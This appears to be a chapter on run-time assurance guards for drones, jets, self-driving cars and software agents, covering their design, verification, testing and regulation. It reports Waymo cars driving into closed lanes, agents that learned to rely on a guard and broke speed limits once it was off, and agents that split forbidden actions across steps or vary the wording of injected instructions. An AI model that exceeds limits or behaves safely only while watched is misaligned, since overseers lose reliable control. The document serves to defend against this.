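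The fallback must not depend on the missing information. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe how NASA built this rule into a guard for an eight-motor drone. The guard warns when the drone receives signals from only eight satellites or its position uncertainty reaches 5 metres. At six satellites or 10 metres, it recommends landing immediately. A separate check allows the drone to hover or fly to a chosen landing place only if the autopilot reports healthy navigation, but it allows an immediate landing at any time.

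NASA made 61 flights in which the guard only recorded what it would have done, then 54 in which it could control the drone. All the flights took place over an empty range with simulated buildings and crowds. Over a real crowd, landing at once could be the most dangerous option. An operator could avoid this situation by planning a route that never puts the drone over people where it is likely to lose its signal.

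### When agent and guard share a sensor

Counting satellites does not protect against spoofing, because counterfeit signals can look plentiful and strong. The guard needs a second source to compare them with. With two sources, it can detect a disagreement but cannot identify the wrong one. If it has three and at most one is false, the middle reading always falls within the range of the correct ones. The sources must be independent, such as satellites, ground transmitters like Safeguard's and a camera that recognises landmarks.

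Suppose the agent's position source has a serious fault on one flight in a thousand, and so does the guard's. If the faults are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. If one in ten of the agent's faults also affects the guard, both fail on about one flight in ten thousand, a hundred times as often. Making the guard's own position source more reliable would barely help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared faults.

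Software guards have this weakness too. If a fraudster has changed a supplier's account number in the company's database, the purchasing agent and its guard both read the false number, and the guard allows the payment. Someone would have to confirm the change another way, such as by calling the phone number on the original contract.

### Waymo's cars and the closed freeway lanes

Construction crews can close a freeway lane overnight and mark it only with cones and signs, so a self-driving car must recognise the closure before it can obey it. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous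 vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then paused freeway rides nationwide. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions.

Similar incidents had happened in the spring. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes six in Phoenix in April, when cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

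Those two causes call for different guards. If a car recognised the closure but gave it too low a priority, a separate guard using the same cameras and recognition software could have blocked the move. If the car did not recognise the closure, that guard would have missed it too, and only a guard with a separate source of information would have helped.

Waymo's remedy in June addressed both causes. New software improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down is sensible when the car is unsure, because it limits the harm if the car is right and causes little trouble if it is wrong. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better. This advance information does not depend on the car's sensors, but it cannot cover unannounced closures.

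The remedy was not enough. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo's only explanation is unusual circumstances, so it is unclear whether the cars failed to recognize the closed lanes this time or had the wrong priorities. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a fix and keeping its driverless cars off freeways altogether in the meantime. A freeway ban is a much cruder limit, but a car can check it against a map.

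### Limits that software agents break over several steps

A guard for a software agent usually has an exact copy of the proposed call. What it may lack is the history that gives the call its meaning. Suppose a company forbids sending staff records to outsiders. Its purchasing agent may look up employees' addresses for deliveries, save files in a shared folder and email suppliers. Each of these actions is acceptable alone, but together they can break the rule:

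| Call | Guard that checks one call at a time | Guard that keeps a record |
|---|---|---|
| Look up staff addresses | Allow | Allow, and mark the agent as holding staff data |
| Save a delivery list | Allow | Allow, and mark the file |
| A second agent opens the file | Allow | Allow, and mark the second agent |
| The second agent emails the file to a supplier | Allow | Ask a manager |

The second guard works because the marks are part of its state, as the farmer's authorisation was in the weedkiller example. Tiffany and colleagues' guard and Nikolaou and colleagues' plan checker also use information beyond a single call. On Toolathlon's long tasks, Tiffany and colleagues' guard blocked twice as many attacks as a list of permitted tools did.

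Keeping a record creates a problem that grows over time, like the jet's position error. Every file made from a marked file is also marked, so after a few weeks the guard might refer almost every email to a manager. The company can slow this with a small trusted program that removes the mark from a file after checking that it contains only, say, the office's delivery address.

The record must also cover every agent that shares a limit. If two purchasing agents each count only their own orders against a monthly cap of 20,000 euros, together they can spend 40,000. If the guard loses its record in a restart, it should treat the cap as reached until it reads the real total from the company's accounts.

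Sometimes the guard has the full history but does not know what a command will change. For example, a request to run a clean-up script does not list the files the script will delete. The guard can run the script on a copy of the folder, list the differences and apply them only if they are within the limits.

Many databases allow something similar through transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect only after a final confirmation. If the agent is supposed to delete 12 expired quotes but the database reports 12,000 deleted rows, the guard can cancel the transaction without losing any data. If no trial run is possible and the guard cannot determine an action's effect, it should refuse the action or ask a person who can find out.

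## Testing the guard and the agent behind it

An operator has to establish three things separately: whether the guard's logic is correct, whether the guard works on the real vehicle, and how the agent behaves when the guard is off. A guard can act late or on bad data even if its logic is correct, and one that works well in flight can hide that the agent would be dangerous without it.

### Proving the logic

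Hobbs, Mote and colleagues sum up the first problem as "who checks the checker?" A second guard to check the first would need a third to check it, so engineers keep the first one simple enough to analyse completely.

Model checking can test a guard with a limited number of states. A program explores every state the guard can reach. The weedkiller guard from earlier is either locked or authorised with up to 60 seconds left on its timer, which makes 61 states if the timer counts whole seconds. Suppose the programmer forgot to lock the valve again after a release. The model checker would try every event in every state and report a sequence that breaks the rule: authorise, release, release. A human tester might never think to request two releases within a minute.

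A drone's position can take infinitely many values, so no program can try them all. Engineers instead write a proof and have a computer check each step, which is called theorem proving. For a switching guard, the proof is by induction. The guard only moves the vehicle between states that pass its test, so if the first state passes, every later one does too, whatever the agent commands.

This argument relies on facts about the rest of the aircraft, such as how far the jet travels while it rolls into a turn. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe assume-guarantee reasoning as a way to keep track of them. Each part gets a contract that lists what it needs from the others and what it provides in return. The jet approaching a fence at 200 metres per second might have these contracts:

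| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | The satellite signals are genuine | The position is correct to within 50 m |
| Monitor | The position is correct to within 50 m | The turn order comes at least 2,750 m from the fence |
| Flight controls | An order from the monitor | The jet reaches 60° of bank within 2 s |
| Fallback turn | 60° of bank, 200 m/s, no wind | The jet gets at most 2,350 m closer to the fence |

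Together, these contracts keep the jet inside the fence. A team that replaces the navigation unit has to recheck only that unit's contract. The table also shows a gap: the turn assumes a speed of 200 metres per second, but no part guarantees that speed. At 220 metres per second, the jet would overshoot the fence by about 540 metres even if every part met its contract.

A proof also cannot show that the operator set the wrong limit. If someone enters the wrong coordinates for a fence, the guard will enforce the fence there. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues cite a description of specification as difficult, unglamorous and arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems.

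### Have Leash and the ways a guard can cause harm

Engineers use hazard analysis to look for requirements that nobody has written down. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues carried one out for Have Leash, the hypothetical formation flight test from earlier sections in which a neural network flies as wingman to a piloted lead aircraft.

Their method, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, starts with the losses nobody would accept. Have Leash has five: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, entry into prohibited airspace and failure to achieve the mission's goals. The team then lists the hazards that could lead to these losses, such as flying too close to another aircraft, and draws a diagram of every signal between people, computers and aircraft. In Have Leash, the network sends commands to the guard, which changes them if necessary and passes them to a selector. The selector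 connects either the guard or the safety pilot to the flight controls.

For each signal, the team asks how it could cause a hazard. A command can be wrong for the situation, missing, early or late, or last too long or too short a time. These are examples in which the guard is at fault:

| Unsafe control action | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Given wrongly | The guard sends a speed in feet per second, and the selector reads it as knots | Agree on one format |
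| Not given | The guard finds no safe command | Alert the pilot |
| Mistimed | A calculation overruns its time slot, so the correction arrives late | Require an answer within part of the slot |
| Wrong duration | The guard ends an avoidance turn while the wingman is still closing on the lead | Hold the turn until the distance is growing |

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues list no duration fault for their own guard, perhaps because it is a filter that calculates a new command every cycle. The table's example would apply to a guard that switches to a prepared turn.

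The unit error shows why proving the algorithm correct is not enough. A command of 500 feet per second is about 296 knots. If the selector reads it as 500 knots, the wingman speeds up by about 200 knots, possibly towards the lead, even though the guard calculated the right speed. No component has broken, so an analysis that considered only broken parts would miss the danger.

A guard can also meet all its requirements and still cause harm. The Have Leash guard measures the distance to the lead aircraft but has no information about its jet wash, the turbulent air behind it. An avoidance manoeuvre could steer the wingman into the wash long enough for it to lose control. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues rely on the safety pilot to handle this danger.

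The analysis changed the design too. The crew may need to set a new geofence during the flight, and the wingman could already be too close to it for the guard to prevent a crossing. After some debate, the team put a check for this in the crew's interface, so that such a fence never reaches the guard. They also decided that the crew should change the fence only while the safety pilot is flying.

Hazard analysis gives no probabilities, and it can miss a danger that nobody on the team thinks of. Many of the Have Leash requirements also end with an instruction to follow a contingency plan, and Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues acknowledge that writing those plans is a substantial task. Some remedies depend on having a crew. The options for handling a fault in the guard's own calculation are a duplicate computer, a check that the output is reasonable, and a safety pilot ready to take over, but only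 the first two are available on an uncrewed aircraft.

### What a clean record proves

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues recommend that designers decide how often the guard may miss a danger and how often it may intervene needlessly. Testers need trials to confirm that a guard achieves those rates, and a short run of successes is weak evidence that it does.

In the September 2024 flights of the X-62A, the guard succeeded on all 14 test points. If a guard fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through $n$ of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

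$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A guard that failed 19 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing all 14 trials.

| Successes without a failure | Highest failure rate left open |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 consecutive successful trials, 214 times as many trials as in the 2024 test campaign. If the guard fails once, the number of trials needed rises to about 4,700.

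Even the 19 per cent figure holds only if the trials were independent, and the 14 test points came from one jet in five flights. If the faults most likely to defeat the guard, such as a misaligned sensor, tend to last for a whole flight, the test points are equivalent to closer to five independent trials. A failure rate as high as 45 per cent would then remain possible.

The trials also have to resemble the operator's intended use. None of the 14 required the guard to avoid a second aircraft, and a human pilot gave all the commands, so the trials are no evidence about mid-air collisions or about commands from an autonomous agent. Repeating the same 14 manoeuvres 200 times would produce many more successes but would not fill either gap.

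A team can learn more from each flight by recording how close the jet came to its limit. Suppose two guards each turn a jet back from a fence 14 times. One always leaves at least 200 metres, while the other leaves anywhere from 5 to 400. Neither lets the jet cross the fence, but the second guard probably came close to failing. Measurements can also test the proof's assumptions directly. If the proof assumes the jet reaches its bank angle within two seconds and the jet takes 1.9, a slightly heavier jet might take too long.

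### Simulation, attacks and cheaper aircraft

Simulation lets engineers run thousands of tests quickly. Three thousand approaches to a fence at 40 seconds each would take 33 hours in real time, but much less on several fast computers. The engineers can add wind, delay messages or cut off the satellite signal without risking an aircraft. But 3,000 simulated successes rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 only for the simulated conditions. If the simulator uses the same equations as the guard, it will repeat the guard's mistakes. For example, a simulator without wind would never reveal that the guard ignores wind. The tests should therefore use a separate, more detailed model that the team has compared with real flights.

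Have Leash can combine simulation with flight. The lead aircraft can be a computer simulation, a ground simulator with a person at the controls, or a real jet. With a simulated lead, the real wingman receives position reports for the simulated aircraft and has to avoid it. The wind, the sensors and the wingman's response are real, but a mistake cannot cause a collision. The team also pays to fly only one aircraft.

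The planned tests cover collision avoidance first, then the geofence, then both together. The neural network flies only after these tests. In some of them, a scripted controller takes its place, because engineers can program a script to fly straight at the lead and repeat exactly the same approach after they change the guard.

Attacks of this kind are good at finding failures, but they don't measure how often the guard will fail in ordinary use. A guard that fails in 2 of 50 attacks might fail far less often with a cooperative agent. Attacks can also lead an operator to underestimate the failure rate, since 50 attacks on the fence would not reveal that the guard fails when a sensor drops out during a gentle turn. To estimate the rate, an operator also needs to test the guard under randomly chosen conditions.

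Using cheaper aircraft can make early flights less risky. The team behind the 2024 flights first tried its blending method on quadrotors, and Shield AI used a light aircraft and a remote-controlled one. Such flights can expose errors in the guard's code, timing and data connections. They show much less about how quickly a fighter rolls or how far it overshoots a load limit, so testers still have to measure both on the final aircraft.

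Testing a software guard costs much less, because a company can run thousands of trial purchase orders through it overnight. But the formula for clean records doesn't apply to an attacker. A guard that stops 2,995 randomly chosen injected instructions may still let one wording through, and an attacker who finds that wording will use it every time.

### Agents that behave safely only while guarded

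None of these tests shows how the agent would behave without the guard. This matters most when developers also use a guard during training, for example to stop an agent from wrecking a real robot while it learns by trial and error. The agent can then come to depend on the guard.

Suppose an agent learning to dock a spacecraft commands full thrust towards the target. The guard slows the spacecraft, it docks safely, and the learning algorithm rewards the agent. But the algorithm records the reward with the agent's proposed command of full thrust. The agent therefore learns that full thrust leads to a successful docking and doesn't learn to brake.

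In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents in simulation to find out how often this happens. The agents learned to balance a pendulum or to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. It also had to obey a speed limit that fell as it approached, from about 0.5 metres per second at 150 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres.

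Each of the four types of guard either switched to a fallback or filtered the agent's command, using either a safe set computed in advance or a simulated fallback. Some agents trained without a guard, and some of these were penalized for breaking limits. Others trained with a guard and received no penalty, were penalized whenever the guard intervened, or learned from the command the guard had sent in place of theirs.

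Hamilton and colleagues also compared two learning algorithms, PPO, which learns only from what the agent's current version has just done, and SAC, which also reuses older experience. They trained ten agents for each of 88 combinations, each with a different random seed, then tested every agent 100 times with the guard on and 100 with it off.

These are the results for PPO agents that learned to dock in two dimensions. The last column gives the average number of time steps in which the agent broke a limit, out of the average run length.

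| Guard during training | Penalty | Docked, guard on | Docked, guard off | Steps breaking a limit, guard off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, precomputed set | No | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Switch, precomputed set | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 of 703 |
| Switch, simulated fallback | No | 92% | 34% | 148 of 176 |
| Switch, simulated fallback | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 of 415 |
| Filter, precomputed set | No | 96% | 23% | 127 of 137 |
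| Filter, precomputed set | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 of 391 |
| Filter, simulated fallback | No | 96% | 19% | 115 of 124 |
| Filter, simulated fallback | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 of 364 |
| None | Yes | 67–91% | 68–93% | 1 of about 740 |

With three of the four guards, agents that received no penalty docked in more than 90 per cent of runs when the guard was on, but in about a third or fewer when it was off. An operator who tested them only with the guard on would have rated them among the best in the study.

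Hamilton and colleagues diagnose dependence mainly from drops in docking success and in the agent's overall score. Unpenalised agents that trained with the precomputed switch docked almost as often without it, but they broke the speed limit for two thirds of the run (last column). They still depended on the guard to dock safely, which docking success alone would not show. Tests for dependence should therefore count violations as well as successes.

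Chance also plays a large part. The agents in the last row trained without a guard, and their docking rate with the guard off ranged from 68 to 93 per cent across four batches that should have been equivalent. A gap of 20 points between two guards may therefore mean little, but a fall from 96 to 19 per cent is far too large to dismiss as chance. Within a combination, the random seed often determined whether an agent became dependent on the guard.

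#### Penalties and corrected actions

Penalising agents for interventions during training usually helped. For agents trained with the filters, it raised the docking rate without the guard from about 20 per cent to almost 80, although they still broke limits in about 40 per cent of steps. For those trained with the precomputed switch, violations almost disappeared. In the three-dimensional task, penalised agents trained with the switch that simulated its fallback docked in 89 per cent of runs with the guard and 92 per cent without it, compared with 50 and 44 per cent for unpenalised agents.

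Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the precomputed switch is the best guard to train with. They suggest that a switch lets the agent explore more freely because it intervenes only at the last moment. The small penalty for interventions may also explain the result. Each intervention deducted 0.001 points, so 200 interventions deducted only 0.2, while a successful docking earned 1. The agent lost at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit.

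The precomputed switch seems to have let the spacecraft exceed the limit. With that guard on, unpenalised agents scored −22.5 on average, which is possible only if they were over the limit for much of the run. Penalised agents that trained with it would therefore have received the larger penalty, which a stricter guard would have prevented. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

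The other remedy is to record the guard's corrected command in the training data, so that braking gets the credit for a safe docking. This mostly failed with PPO, whose agents docked in at most 3 per cent of runs, with or without the guard. On the pendulum task they kept the rod up for all 200 steps with the guard, but without it they dropped the rod after 65 steps on average. Hamilton and colleagues think the corrections kept the agents from exploring alternatives. PPO's calculations also assume that the agent chose the recorded command, which is untrue after a correction. SAC does not need that assumption, and its agents balanced the pendulum well with corrected commands. However, they rarely learned to dock under any arrangement, partly because the rewards had been set with PPO in mind.

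Overall, training without a guard and penalising violations was the most reliable method. That is fine in simulation, where a crash does no damage, but for training on real hardware Hamilton and colleagues recommend a guard with a penalty for interventions. The results come from three simple simulated tasks, so the percentages should not be applied to a fighter or a language model, but the mechanism could affect any agent that learns behind a guard. A purchasing agent trained behind a spending cap could learn to keep ordering until the guard blocks it.

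An agent's dependence on its guard matters even if the operator never plans to turn the guard off, because a dependent agent triggers the guard more often and so gives it more chances to fail. An operator can measure dependence by running the agent unguarded in simulation and by counting how often the guard intervenes in real flights. For Have Leash's final two objectives, the team would fly one network trained without a guard and another trained with one, which would let them compare the two in the air.

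### What the standard and the regulators accept

ASTM's F3269 is the main published standard for building a guard of this kind, and its worked examples include a machine-learning autopilot. A developer uses the standard to derive requirements for the guard, adds them to the specification of the whole aircraft, and then verifies that the aircraft meets them. The agent may be software that cannot go through the usual approval process, including car components or products whose source code is unavailable, but the guard must go through it. The standard doesn't cover the integration of hardware and software, which can introduce errors such as the mix-up of feet per second and knots.

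Following the standard is not the same as getting a regulator's approval. ASTM notes in the standard's introduction that no accepted formal guidance existed at the time for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. An FAA employee co-wrote Nagarajan and colleagues' paper on the second revision, but this does not commit the agency.

The FAA states on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles and priorities for developing new methods. According to Airways, the roadmap distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in use, and favours introducing AI gradually.

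Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA intended to ask applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a route to certification early in development. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, assesses run time assurance as one of several possible methods. A developer has to agree on the evidence with the FAA for each project, because a roadmap and a research report do not give a general right to fly a neural network behind a guard.

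The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more detailed proposals. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sorts AI by how much people are involved. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A neural network that flies an uncrewed aircraft by itself would be level 3.

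In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover levels 1 and 2. They leave reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the X-62A's dogfighting agents, for later. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it will at first limit how critical an AI system's job may be, and will not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service.

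In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper for comment. It extends the technical guidance to reinforcement learning and level 3, but developers cannot yet treat it as a settled route to approval.

ASTM's F3269 allows an agent with no conventional assurance if the guard is good enough, while EASA wants evidence about the AI itself, including how the developer selected the training data and whether the model performs reliably on new data. EASA's conference paper does not mention run time assurance, but it states that the effort should match the risk and how far people rely on the AI. A developer could therefore argue that a strong guard justifies less evidence about the agent.

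EASA already accepts a similar argument for AI tools that aviation organisations use. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may not need separate qualification. A flight guard is a weaker case because it checks only whether a command would break one of the written limits, so a command can pass and still be a bad way to fly.
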